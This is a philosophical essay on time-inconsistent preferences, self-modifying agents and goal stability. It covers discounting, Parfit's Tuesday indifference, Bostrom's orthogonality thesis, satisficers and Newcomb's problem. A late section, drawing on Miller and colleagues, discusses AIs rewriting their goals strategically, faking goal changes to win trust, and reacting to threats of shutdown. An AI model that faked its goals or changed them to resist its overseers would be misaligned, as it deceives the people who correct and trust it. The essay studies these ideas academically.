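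But on the time-slice view, the woman still has a reason to revise. On day 0 she can do things that will affect day 30, and some of them are worth doing by the weights she has then. The view rules out only the claim that on day 30 she must carry out a plan because she once made it. It therefore permits some ways of dealing with the inconsistency and undermines others.

### Four repairs

Lattimore and Hutter give an example that lets us compare the repairs. At step 1 an agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and then get 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

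| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't see its own inconsistency plans at step 1 to get rewards of 1, 1 and 3, which score 9. At step 2 it changes its mind and takes the 3, so it ends up with rewards that scored only 5 at step 1.

One way an agent can fix its inconsistency is to bind its later selves to its present plan. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A saver can sign up for automatic pension deductions that take a month's notice to cancel, or promise a friend that they will save. In the example, binding secures the rewards that score 9. An agent that can rewrite its own weights doesn't need external constraints like these, because it can make its later self want to carry out the plan.

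If the agent cannot bind itself, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. It works backwards, predicting what the last self will do, then what the self before that will do in response, and so on. At step 1 the agent foresees that it would take the 3 at step 2, which makes continuing worth 5 to it, so it takes the 4 immediately for a score of 8. Game theorists call the resulting plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no self can improve on it by changing only its own move. Binding itself would raise the agent's score from 8 to 9, so it would give up any amount less than 1 for a means of doing so.

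Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists in every case their model covers, but there may be several. The agent with the two-step horizon, which kept postponing its reward until it got nothing, has exactly two. In one, it collects at any odd-numbered step it reaches, so it gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it collects at even-numbered steps, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. In both, each self's choice makes sense given what the next self will do. The first self can pick the second equilibrium because it moves first, but in general it is unclear how the selves would settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a reason to give an agent consistent weights from the start. Playing an equilibrium makes the agent's conduct predictable, but the selves' weights still conflict, so they still disagree about what would be best.

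The third repair is to keep to the first plan without being bound to it. The agent reaches step 2, would prefer to take the 3, and takes the 1 anyway because that was the plan. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen call this being resolute, and consider it rational if adopting the plan served the agent well. Greene proposes a related rule, "inceptive maximization", under which an agent follows the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. On the time-slice view, all such rules are mistaken because they give an earlier self authority over a later one.

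Resoluteness can be hard to accept. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it whether you drink or not. Gauthier and McClennen hold that someone who did well to form the plan should drink, though by then there is nothing left to gain. Michael Bratman's version is more cautious. He thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that people should consider how they will see the plan once it is finished. That would help the self-torturer, who would plan to stop at some comfortable setting and foresee regret if he kept going, but it would not settle whether he should stop at 10 or at 15.

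Thoma doubts that resisting temptation needs a special principle of resoluteness. If a passing preference misrepresents what an agent more basically desires, the agent usually has an ordinary reason not to act on it. In that case, the agent's deeper desires determine how it should revise itself, and it had those desires before the revision began.

The fourth possibility is for the selves to compromise, perhaps by adding up their scores for the two plans they disagree about. Taking 1, 1 and 3 then scores 9 + 6 = 15, and taking 1, 3 and 0 scores 5 + 9 = 14, so the first plan wins. If the step-2 self doubles its weights, it still makes the same choices, but the totals become 21 and 23, and the second plan wins. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which scale is correct, so the selves need a further principle for deciding how much each of them counts.

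### The date of the revision

Suppose the woman choosing between $100 and $110 decides to freeze her weights. On the day she does this, she notes how much weight she gives to each calendar date, and she uses those weights from then on. She is time-consistent from that day, since her weights no longer depend on how far away a date is, but the weights she ends up with depend on which day she froze them.

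| Day she freezes her weights | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100/21 = 4.76 | 110/22 = 5.00 | $110 |
| 20 | 100/11 = 9.09 | 110/12 = 9.17 | $110 |
| 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | Either |
| 22 | 100/9 = 11.11 | 110/10 = 11.00 | $100 |

If she freezes before day 21, she waits for the $110. If she freezes after it, she takes the $100. If she freezes on day 21, she is indifferent, and will still be indifferent on day 30. She is consistent in every case, but freezing on day 22 instead of day 20 changes what she gets.

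The early revision also affects her other choices. Before any revision, she would give up $100 today only for more than $200 tomorrow. If she freezes her weights on day 0, then by day 30 she will give up $100 that day for anything above $103.23 the next. She becomes more patient as time passes because her weights fell most steeply over the earliest dates, which have now passed.

Her choice depends on her starting weights as well as the date she freezes them. If her formula had been 1/(1 + 0.05 × delay), which falls much more slowly, she would value the $110 at about $104.80 even on day 30, so she would wait for it no matter when she froze her weights.

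The repair she chooses can be just as decisive. Suppose she makes it on day 0, with her original formula. She gets the $110 if she freezes her weights or keeps to her first plan. If she treats her later selves as players in a game, she gets the $100, because the self on day 30 makes the final choice and will take it. A compromise among her selves can produce either result. If her selves on days 0 to 30 vote, 21 prefer to wait, nine prefer the $100 and one is indifferent, so she waits. If they add up their values instead, with each self giving a weight of 1 to money on its own day, the $100 wins by about 403 to 336.

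She might also switch to geometric discounting, but then she would have to choose a γ. To keep day 30 at its day-0 weight of 1/31, she would need a γ of about 0.892. A geometric discounter waits only if γ is above about 0.909, so she would take the $100. She would be consistent, but she would have given up the plan she wanted to protect. A higher γ could save the plan, but no single γ matches all her present weights. For example, keeping tomorrow's weight at 0.5 would require a γ of 0.5, which would give day 30 almost no weight.

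Time consistency does not choose among these results. Her starting weights, the date and the repair rule decide which payment she gets.

Not all of these repairs are arbitrary from her point of view. If she can freely rewrite her weights, and judges the future by the weights she has now, she will freeze them, because any other repair might lead to a choice that she now ranks lower. Goal-content integrity therefore determines the repair rule for an agent with complete control over itself, but not the date, since on any day she would freeze that day's weights. On day 10 she wants to secure the $110, but on day 25 she would be glad she had not.

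Greene's rule would favour the woman's weights at the beginning. Anyone applying it would then have to say when the beginning was, and why her weights on that day should count for more than her later ones. Without an answer, the beginning is just the day she first noticed the problem and could act on it.

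## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

An agent can be time-consistent even when its concern for an experience depends on the calendar in ways that look absurd. The best-known example began with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who cares greatly, and equally, about pleasure and pain in every part of his future except its Tuesdays. He never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he cares about his pain in the normal way. Given a choice between a very painful operation next Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday.

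The man has no false beliefs that would explain this. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is just a conventional name. He doesn't see the pain as a penance or a way to toughen himself. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) adds that he knows he will regret his choice and doesn't care about that either. Parfit concludes that the preference is irrational in itself, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

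Parfit argues against followers of Hume, who think that a desire can be irrational only if it rests on a false belief or on bad reasoning. He agrees with them about simple tastes. If one person loves cold showers and another hates them, neither is making a mistake. But he objects to caring less about one of two equally bad pains because it falls on the wrong side of an arbitrary line. Another of his examples is a man who cares equally about the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now.

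He is also time-inconsistent. He scores the two pains at 1.5 and 2 today, but in two months both will be less than a year away, and he will score them at 3 and 2. He would be consistent if the line were at a fixed date, but the line would be just as arbitrary. Parfit's Tuesday case also combines an arbitrary preference with a change of mind.

### Hortense and Indy

Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), which Petersen (2016) discusses in *Superintelligence as superethical*, imagines a character named Hortense, a literal version of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every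 detail of the plan. Street calls her "a person at war with herself". Hortense might decide that the savings aren't worth the fuss and pay for the anaesthetic, as anyone else would, though not because she cares now about the pain. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* makes the general point that such an agent cannot automatically trust its future self to carry out its plans.

Street's other character, Indy, has a psychology that changes every seven days because of an imaginary evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but he is as calm about it as a Buddhist monk might be about hot coals. He doesn't mind Tuesday pain before, during or after it, so he books the painful operation, turns up for it and doesn't regret it.

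Suppose the Tuesday operation causes 10 units of pain and the Wednesday operation causes 1. The scores measure pain, so each agent chooses the operation with the lower score.

| Agent | Day of comparison | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Score for Tuesday | Score for Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hortense | Monday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |
| Hortense | Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | Wednesday |
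| Indy | Monday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |
| Indy | Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that a time-consistent agent who initially gives a date zero weight must keep giving it zero weight. Hortense is time-inconsistent because her weight for each Tuesday jumps from 0 to 1 when the day arrives, while Indy is consistent because his stays at 0. On Monday they have the same weights and book the same operation, so Hortense's inconsistency comes from what she will want on Tuesday, however strange her Monday preference may be.

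### An agent who really suffers on Tuesdays

Street thinks that Indy, imagined in detail, does not seem obviously irrational. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) responds that Indy may not really be suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon where he lost track of the days, he might notice that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. Pain on Tuesdays is a different experience for him, so he may prefer to have his pains when they won't distress him, as most people would. Petersen likewise sees Indy as someone who always avoids the distress that pain normally causes.

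Chappell therefore proposes another agent, whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. This uniform agent must know what day it is to know whether he cares about his pain. If it is Tuesday but he believes it isn't, his pain feels as agonizing as on any other day.

Chappell tests these agents with a machine that can produce any experience. They choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps after being brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday. The uniform agent chooses Tuesday. The machine takes away Indy's usual calm, so either choice is awkward for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is accepting worse suffering because of its date, and he no longer seems reasonable.

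The dilemma weakens Street's defence of Indy, but it doesn't make anyone time-inconsistent. The uniform agent gives zero weight to Tuesdays on every day of the week, just as Indy does in the table, so he is time-consistent too. The brainwashing wouldn't change his preferences about Tuesdays. In the machine he would want the suffering to stop, but only because someone had deceived him about the date. Chappell still finds him as irrational as Parfit's original man.

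Perhaps no one can be in agony without wanting it to stop. David Sobel, whose view Shemmer (2020) examines in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, thinks that being in agony involves disliking it and that this dislike is a kind of desire. If so, the uniform agent does want his Tuesday agony to end. He can still be time-consistent if he gives this desire no weight in deciding what to do, though he might fail a broader standard of coherence. If the desire makes him cancel the operation, he is in the same position as Hortense.

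### How Hortense would revise herself

Hortense has a practical reason to change, because her conflict costs her either what she pays the thugs or what she would have saved on anaesthetic. But if she can rewrite her weights, she will freeze them as they are rather than start caring about future Tuesdays, for the same reason as the woman choosing between $100 and $110.

On a Monday, Hortense gives zero weight to every future Tuesday. On a Tuesday, she cares about that day's pain but still gives zero weight to all later Tuesdays. So whenever she freezes her weights, she will be indifferent to every later Tuesday, even when it arrives. Unlike for the woman with the two payments, the date on which Hortense freezes her weights affects only how she treats that day.

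Afterwards, Hortense resembles Chappell's uniform agent. She still suffers on Tuesdays, but the suffering never affects her decisions, so she can have her cheap surgery without the thugs. Reflection has ended her conflict by making her odd preference permanent.

Other ways of making her choices consistent can give different results. If she treats her later selves as players in a game, she will foresee that she would cancel the Tuesday operation, so she will book the Wednesday one. She could also let her seven selves from the previous Wednesday through Tuesday vote. Six would choose the Tuesday operation, and only the Tuesday self would object. If they instead added up the pain that each of them minds, the Tuesday operation would count for 10, all from the Tuesday self, and the Wednesday operation for 7, one from each self, so they would choose Wednesday. But if the Wednesday operation caused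 2 units of pain, it would count for 14 and they would choose Tuesday. Time consistency doesn't favour caring about Tuesday's pain all week over being indifferent to it even on Tuesday.

### Whether later reasons count now

Sobel proposed in 2011 that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. This principle would settle Hortense's choice, because she will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid pain and so has a reason on Monday to pay for the anaesthetic. It gives Indy no such reason, because he won't mind the pain when it comes. Sobel compares the principle to the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which also directs an agent's existing concerns towards suitable actions.

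Shemmer replies that Sobel's justification is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves one's concerns, but whether one's later concerns should count now is what is in dispute. The principle also has unwelcome results. Suppose you know that you will lose your intellectual interests and devote your life to making money, which doesn't attract you now. According to the principle, you should already be working to make your later self rich. Shemmer thinks that later reasons count only sometimes, depending on how stable a person's attitudes to the future ought to be. Street, as Shemmer reads her, thinks that only present desires give an agent reasons, so Tuesday's horror gives Hortense no reason on Monday unless she already cares about it.

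Even if Sobel is right, his principle doesn't favour avoiding pain over seeking it. If Hortense craved agony on Tuesdays instead of dreading it, she would have a reason on Monday to arrange some. Chappell raises a similar objection to the view that all reasons come from desires. On that view, a desire to suffer, or to count blades of grass, matters as much as an equally strong desire to avoid agony.

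### Bostrom's use of the example

Bostrom quotes Parfit's description to illustrate his own distinction between intelligence and rationality. He says such an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", and so be highly intelligent, even if it lacked a sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality might require. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational.

This is plausible for the uniform agent, who can compare prices, predict pain and keep appointments as well as anyone. But the man in the passage Bostrom quotes cares about his pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes, which makes him like Hortense. Petersen argues that Hortense is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own standards, because she appears to change her final goals twice a week, contrary to goal-content integrity.

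Petersen is right that Hortense's instability gives her a reason to change. It doesn't follow that she is bad at planning, since outwitting a later self who knows the whole plan would take considerable skill. She could be highly intelligent, although she might not stay divided for long if she could rewrite herself. Bostrom's exception for self-modifying minds allows for this. If she froze her weights, her successor would be just as intelligent and would still ignore pain on Tuesdays.

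*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, uses the example against Bostrom. It argues that people evolved to reproduce but used their general reasoning ability to work out that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, and that an AI might work this out too. But the people who reached this conclusion were judging an imaginary man's preference, and they already cared about their own pain on Tuesdays. An agent with the preference could understand their argument and still schedule a painful operation for a future Tuesday. The post's argument also needs the claim that an agent that recognised its preference as irrational would give it up.

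### A standard about content

Anyone who wants to condemn the uniform agent could use a stricter structural test that Chappell considers, which requires agents to treat like cases alike. If pain is worth avoiding on other days and feels no different on Tuesdays, an agent should regard Tuesday pain as equally worth avoiding. The uniform agent fails this test, but Indy may pass because pain is a different experience for him on Tuesdays.

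But the uniform agent could pass a consistency test by ceasing to care about pain on the other six days too. He would then treat every day alike, indifferent to all his future agony. Chappell thinks this would compound the original error and leave him "more consistently irrational".

The requirement also depends on a judgement about which cases are alike. Any two days differ in some way, and some differences matter to people for reasons that others can understand. A religious woman might refuse an operation on a holy day and accept a more painful one the next day. Calling the uniform agent's distinction arbitrary requires judging that how a pain feels matters and that its date alone doesn't, which is already partly a judgement about content. Petersen quotes Michael Smith's conclusion, from a 2009 discussion of Parfit's example, that no clear line separates theories with purely procedural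 principles of rationality from those that add substantive ones.

Another suggestion is that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such a preference. Parfit saw two ways to read this. In the first, "thinking clearly" is defined to exclude the preference, so someone must already have decided which desires are irrational. In the second, the suggestion is a prediction about what clear thinkers would want. That prediction may be false, and even if it were correct, it wouldn't explain what was wrong with the preference.

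Parfit judges desires by their content. In *On What Matters* (2011), he holds that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, whatever they desire. By this standard, the uniform agent, Hortense on a Monday and the person who is indifferent to all agony each ignore a reason they have. Parfit thinks a purely procedural account of rationality cannot supply this reason, but Smith argues in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that a desire to avoid agony might follow from a demanding form of coherence.

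## Goals that undermine themselves

Some goals concern the agent's own mind, such as wanting to be stupid or wanting to hold a certain belief whether or not it is true. Others concern the outside world but are easier to achieve with a different mind. An agent with either kind of goal may change itself once it reflects, in ways that depend on the goal. If reflection ever selects goals by their content, it is likely to do so in these cases.

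### The mind that wants to be stupid

Bostrom imagines a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. It would probably be good at getting what it wants, and it would look for the quickest way to lose its intelligence. Afterwards it might still want to be stupid and be content. In that case, reflection would not have made it reject the goal.

Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. A self-improving AI with this goal would turn down every upgrade. Someone could still build it intelligent from the start, so an agent can have both intelligence and this goal.

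An intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, because its goal is about itself. A second mind could want the first to be stupid and remain intelligent for as long as it needed to achieve that. The first mind might even build the second to stop anyone from restoring its intelligence. A mind that wanted every mind to be stupid would have to change itself last, because it would need its intelligence to change the others.

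A hopeless goal need not be unstable in this way. Armstrong points out that an intelligent agent could try to disprove a basic rule of logic within classical logic. It would quickly realize that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. He contrasts this with an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is one that a given consistent formal system cannot prove. Each time the agent becomes more intelligent, its goal refers to a different version and so to a different statement. The word "soon" caused the same problem for the agent with the two-step horizon.

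An agent may also give up intelligence as a means to something else. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI whose remaining work required little thought might likewise reduce its intelligence to save resources. It would keep its goal, which need not have anything to do with intelligence.

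Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts self-referential contradictions among four possible weaknesses in Bostrom's theory and Stephen Omohundro's earlier work. He finds the criticisms "far from conclusive". Some combinations of intelligence and goals can last only a limited time, as with a mind that wants to be stupid, but Bostrom and Armstrong both made an exception for that case.

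### Aims that a different disposition would serve better

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well on the whole. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible.

Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. A stranger could drive him home, and he offers the stranger a large reward, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so both know he won't pay. The stranger leaves him there. Parfit would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

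According to Parfit, this does not show that the Self-interest Theory is false, or even that it fails in its own terms. The theory's aim is for his life to go well, so it requires him to become trustworthy if he can, although he may then sometimes act against his own interests. It might also require everyone to believe some other theory. Parfit calls a theory that does this "self-effacing" and argues that it could still be true, because a theory can be true even if believing it harms people.

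*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) objects to Parfit's use of the same defence for moral theories. If people fail to achieve a theory's aims by trying to follow it, they may fail for the same reason when they try to adopt the dispositions it recommends. For example, someone who takes up friendship in order to be happier may find that this motive gets in the way of caring about the friend. An agent that can rewrite itself may avoid this difficulty by deleting the motive once the change is complete.

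Parfit also argues that a useful disposition isn't necessarily a correct one. In his example, you enslave him on a desert island by threatening to blow it up, and you always carry out your threats. It is rational for him to become someone who visibly ignores threats, because you would then have no reason to make any. But one day you forget that he has changed and threaten him over a coconut. He ignores the threat, so you blow up the island and you both die. Parfit thinks he was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Likewise, an agent's old goal may give it a good reason to adopt a new goal, even if the new one is no better.

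A theory is directly self-defeating if successfully following it, rather than merely trying to, causes people's aims to be worse achieved. Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory cannot be directly self-defeating for one person acting alone, because it gives that person the same aim at all times. A theory that tells people to satisfy their present preferences can be self-defeating in this way. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, uses an example from Brian Hedden. A left-wing nobleman aged 20 knows that he will inherit $100,000 at 60 and will be right-wing by then. He signs a contract that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he gives the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would have preferred to make neither.

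The nobleman has the same problem as the saver, and becoming consistent would not settle which side he should support. Fullhart argues that even direct self-defeat is no reason to reject a theory, because the theory can still be internally consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. An agent can therefore have a practical reason to replace its method of making decisions without having found anything false in it.

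### Satisficers that become maximizers

A satisficer may have such a reason. The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself is likely to turn into a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer that then finds a plan may be easier than finding a good enough plan as a satisficer. Unless other agents punish maximizers, the change cannot lower the expected result.

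One objection is that a satisficer has no need to change if it already expects to reach its target. A commenter on the post describes a case where it does. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, because 9 meets her target.

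| Sally's way of deciding | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, she can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer, so she rewrites herself. Another commenter observes that she wouldn't need to if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, since she would plan to turn down the 9. Her trouble resembles time inconsistency, because she wants her later self to refuse an offer that it would accept.

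If her target were 8.5, staying as she is and becoming a maximizer would both be good enough, so her goal would give her no reason to prefer either. Her choice might depend on which option she thought of first.

Other commenters instead define a satisficer as an agent for which paperclips beyond the ninth have no value. Both rows of the table then score 8.5, so the agent has no reason to change. It would also turn down some gambles that Sally would accept. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which meets Sally's target, but it is almost worthless to an agent that wants only nine. The post's author replies that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a limit on how much utility it can get.

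The two definitions put the limit in different places. If the limit is part of what the agent values, goal-content integrity gives the agent a reason to keep it. Sally has no such reason, because she values every extra paperclip and uses her target only to decide when to stop looking for a better plan. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If Sally wanted an expected total of exactly 8.5, she would have a reason not to become a maximizer, because maximizing would overshoot that total.

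Sally wants paperclips both before and after she rewrites herself, so her case doesn't show that intelligence favours one final goal over another. It does suggest that making an AI easily satisfied may not make it safe.

### The successor of a causal decision theorist

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, a standard test of the theory, a reliable predictor offers an agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the box. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, in which case the agent gets only $1,000.

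If the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, it will become an agent that takes only the closed box, because this change causes the predictor to put in the $1 million. But if the predictor has already examined it, rewriting itself cannot affect whether the money is there, so it will want its successor to take both boxes. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday will therefore treat predictors differently depending on whether they examined it before or after Monday.

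AI researchers call this successor "son of CDT". Yudkowsky compares it with updateless decision theory, which roughly means following the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation. An updateless agent takes only the closed box in both cases. Yudkowsky thinks both ways of deciding seem reflectively consistent, so an AI that started with a bad decision theory could not be relied on to correct it.

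The causal decision theorist wants money throughout. The kind of agent it becomes depends on its original theory and the date of the rewrite, much as the payment the woman took depended on her starting weights and the day she froze them.

### Changing a goal to influence others

Parfit's stranded driver would have gained from becoming trustworthy because the stranger could see what he was like. An AI might change its final goals for similar reasons. Bostrom recognized this when he listed exceptions to goal-content integrity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes such situations as "rare and artificial". For example, a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

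Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, think that an AI would have a vast number of opportunities to benefit from changing its own goals. In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. She doesn't believe the promise, because once she has been nice, the AI would only lose by rewarding her. Suppose that her being nice is worth 10 paperclips to the AI and the reward uses up 3. If the AI gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises and lets Alice see the change, it gains 7 paperclips instead of none.

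Alice responds to the AI's goal itself, so acting differently without changing the goal would not be enough. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an AI to change its goal mainly when it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goals. The AI would do even better by faking the change, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

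The new goal can be very different from the old one. An agent bargaining over $100 might make itself hate any share below $80. Its opponent would probably give in, but if both agents did this, they would get nothing. A paperclip maximizer that expected to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that enemies trying to hurt it would make large numbers of them and serve its original goal.

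A paperclip maximizer might come to care about its programmers if they threatened to switch it off, or about thumbtacks if it needed a thumbtack maximizer as an ally. In both examples, the maximizer judges a change to its goals by whether it serves the old goal. The other agents determine which change does, and the maximizer works this out by reflection.

Bostrom mentions a reason for changing goals that doesn't depend on anyone observing the change. An evidential decision theorist, which considers what its choices indicate as well as what they cause, might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. He notes that it could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had the goal. Changes that save storage are less significant. An AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false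 can, once it has a proof, delete the half of its goal that no longer applies without changing how it acts.

### When the old goal loses control

A series of changes can end badly for the original goal even if the agent approves each one. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each expects this to serve its original goal better. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

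Suppose war would leave them with 4 paperclips and 4 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 20 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War scores 4 on their shared goal and giving in scores 10, so they give in. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips. War would have been better for its original goal, but it no longer acts on that goal.

It could have protected itself by adding a rule to its new goal against any later change that was worse for paperclips. But this would have made it a less reliable ally, since a thumbtack maximizer might not trust an agent with that rule.

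Fierce competition could replace even more of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology, competing for scarce resources and unable to agree on limits. Each gets more resources if it devotes more of its utility function to influencing the others, and any that falls slightly behind dies. The survivors end up giving almost all the weight to influencing each other. They might converge on nearly the same goal, but if, for example, aggressive agents do best against passive ones and worst against each other, a mixture of the two could persist.

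Here the environment does select goals, partly by their content. It favours goals that help an agent survive among its rivals, and would do so even if the agents changed at random and never reflected. Reflection lets them find these goals sooner.

Miller and colleagues see their examples as a challenge to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, which says that in any environment almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The weak thesis says only that almost any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. Their January 2020 draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, already made this distinction, but they added the word "Strong" to the title only when the paper was published.

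Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals "could in principle" be combined is closer to the weak thesis, which these examples do not refute. The examples do count against the view that an AI will keep its original goal whatever other agents it deals with. But Miller and colleagues write that an AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would probably keep its goal, because it would not need to win anyone's trust. They also write that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of AI. In the story that opens their paper, the paperclip maximizer eventually gives paperclips only a small share of its concern, yet the resources it spends on them could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

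## Smith's argument from coherence to helping and not interfering

Michael Smith thinks that an ideal agent would care about others even if nobody bargained with it or threatened it. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, might come to care about thumbtacks because it needs an ally. Smith argues that an agent without concern for others falls short as an agent because its mind is less coherent than it could be. If he is right, every ideal agent has some specific goals in common, even though the test of coherence starts from the structure of its mind.

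Hume held that reason cannot criticize a final desire. On his view, a man who tortures a baby for fun need not have made any mistake, if he knows what he is doing and wants fun more than anything else. Smith accepts Hume's account of how desires and beliefs produce action, but argues that an ideal agent must have certain final desires.

Smith starts from an observation by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. Smith thinks agents come with such a standard too. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on its desires, so a good agent does both well.

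### The argument in steps

Smith's 2013 version of the argument runs as follows.

1. An ideal agent fully exercises two capacities, one for knowing the world and one for realizing its desires in it. It does so robustly, which means that it would still do so if the facts or its desires were very different.
2. If Hume is right, an ideal agent can want anything. It could therefore want to believe something whether or not it is true.
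3. That desire sets the two capacities against each other. To realize the desire, the agent must hold the belief even if it is false. To know the world, the agent must give up the belief if it is false.
4. A more coherent agent is closer to the ideal. A dominant desire not to interfere with its own knowing would remove the conflict, so an ideal agent has this desire.
5. To be ideal now, an agent must do what it can now to be ideal later. It therefore also wants not to interfere with its later knowing, and to make sure that it will still be able to know things.
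6. The same is true of its capacity to realize its desires, both now and later.
7. Other agents' capacities can also depend on what it does, and it would be arbitrary to protect only its own. An ideal agent therefore wants not to interfere with anyone's use of the two capacities, and wants to help everyone to have them.

Smith calls a desire dominant if it overrides every desire that an agent could lack and still be ideal. He calls the desires in the last step of his argument the desires to help and not interfere.

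Suppose a novelist wants to believe that her new book is good. If it is good, she can know this and have the belief she wants. If it is bad, she can't both know this and keep the belief she wants, however skilled she is. If she has Smith's dominant desire, she reads the reviews and accepts the bad news. She is disappointed, but she has acted on what she wanted most, like anyone who gives up a weaker desire for a stronger one.

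A follower of Hume could reply that an ideal agent is scored separately on knowledge and on realizing its desires, and that raising one score sometimes lowers the other. Smith thinks we should accept such a divided ideal only if nothing would make the agent more unified. He believes the dominant desire would unify it, and he can think of nothing else that would do it as well. An agent with no desires about its own beliefs would also avoid the conflict, but only until it acquired such a desire, so it would not be robust in the sense used in the first step.

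Much of the argument therefore depends on robustness. An agent that wants only paperclips rarely has a reason to deceive itself, because false beliefs usually leave it with fewer paperclips. Its two capacities hardly ever conflict. It needs Smith's dominant desire only if we judge it by how well it would do if it had other desires.

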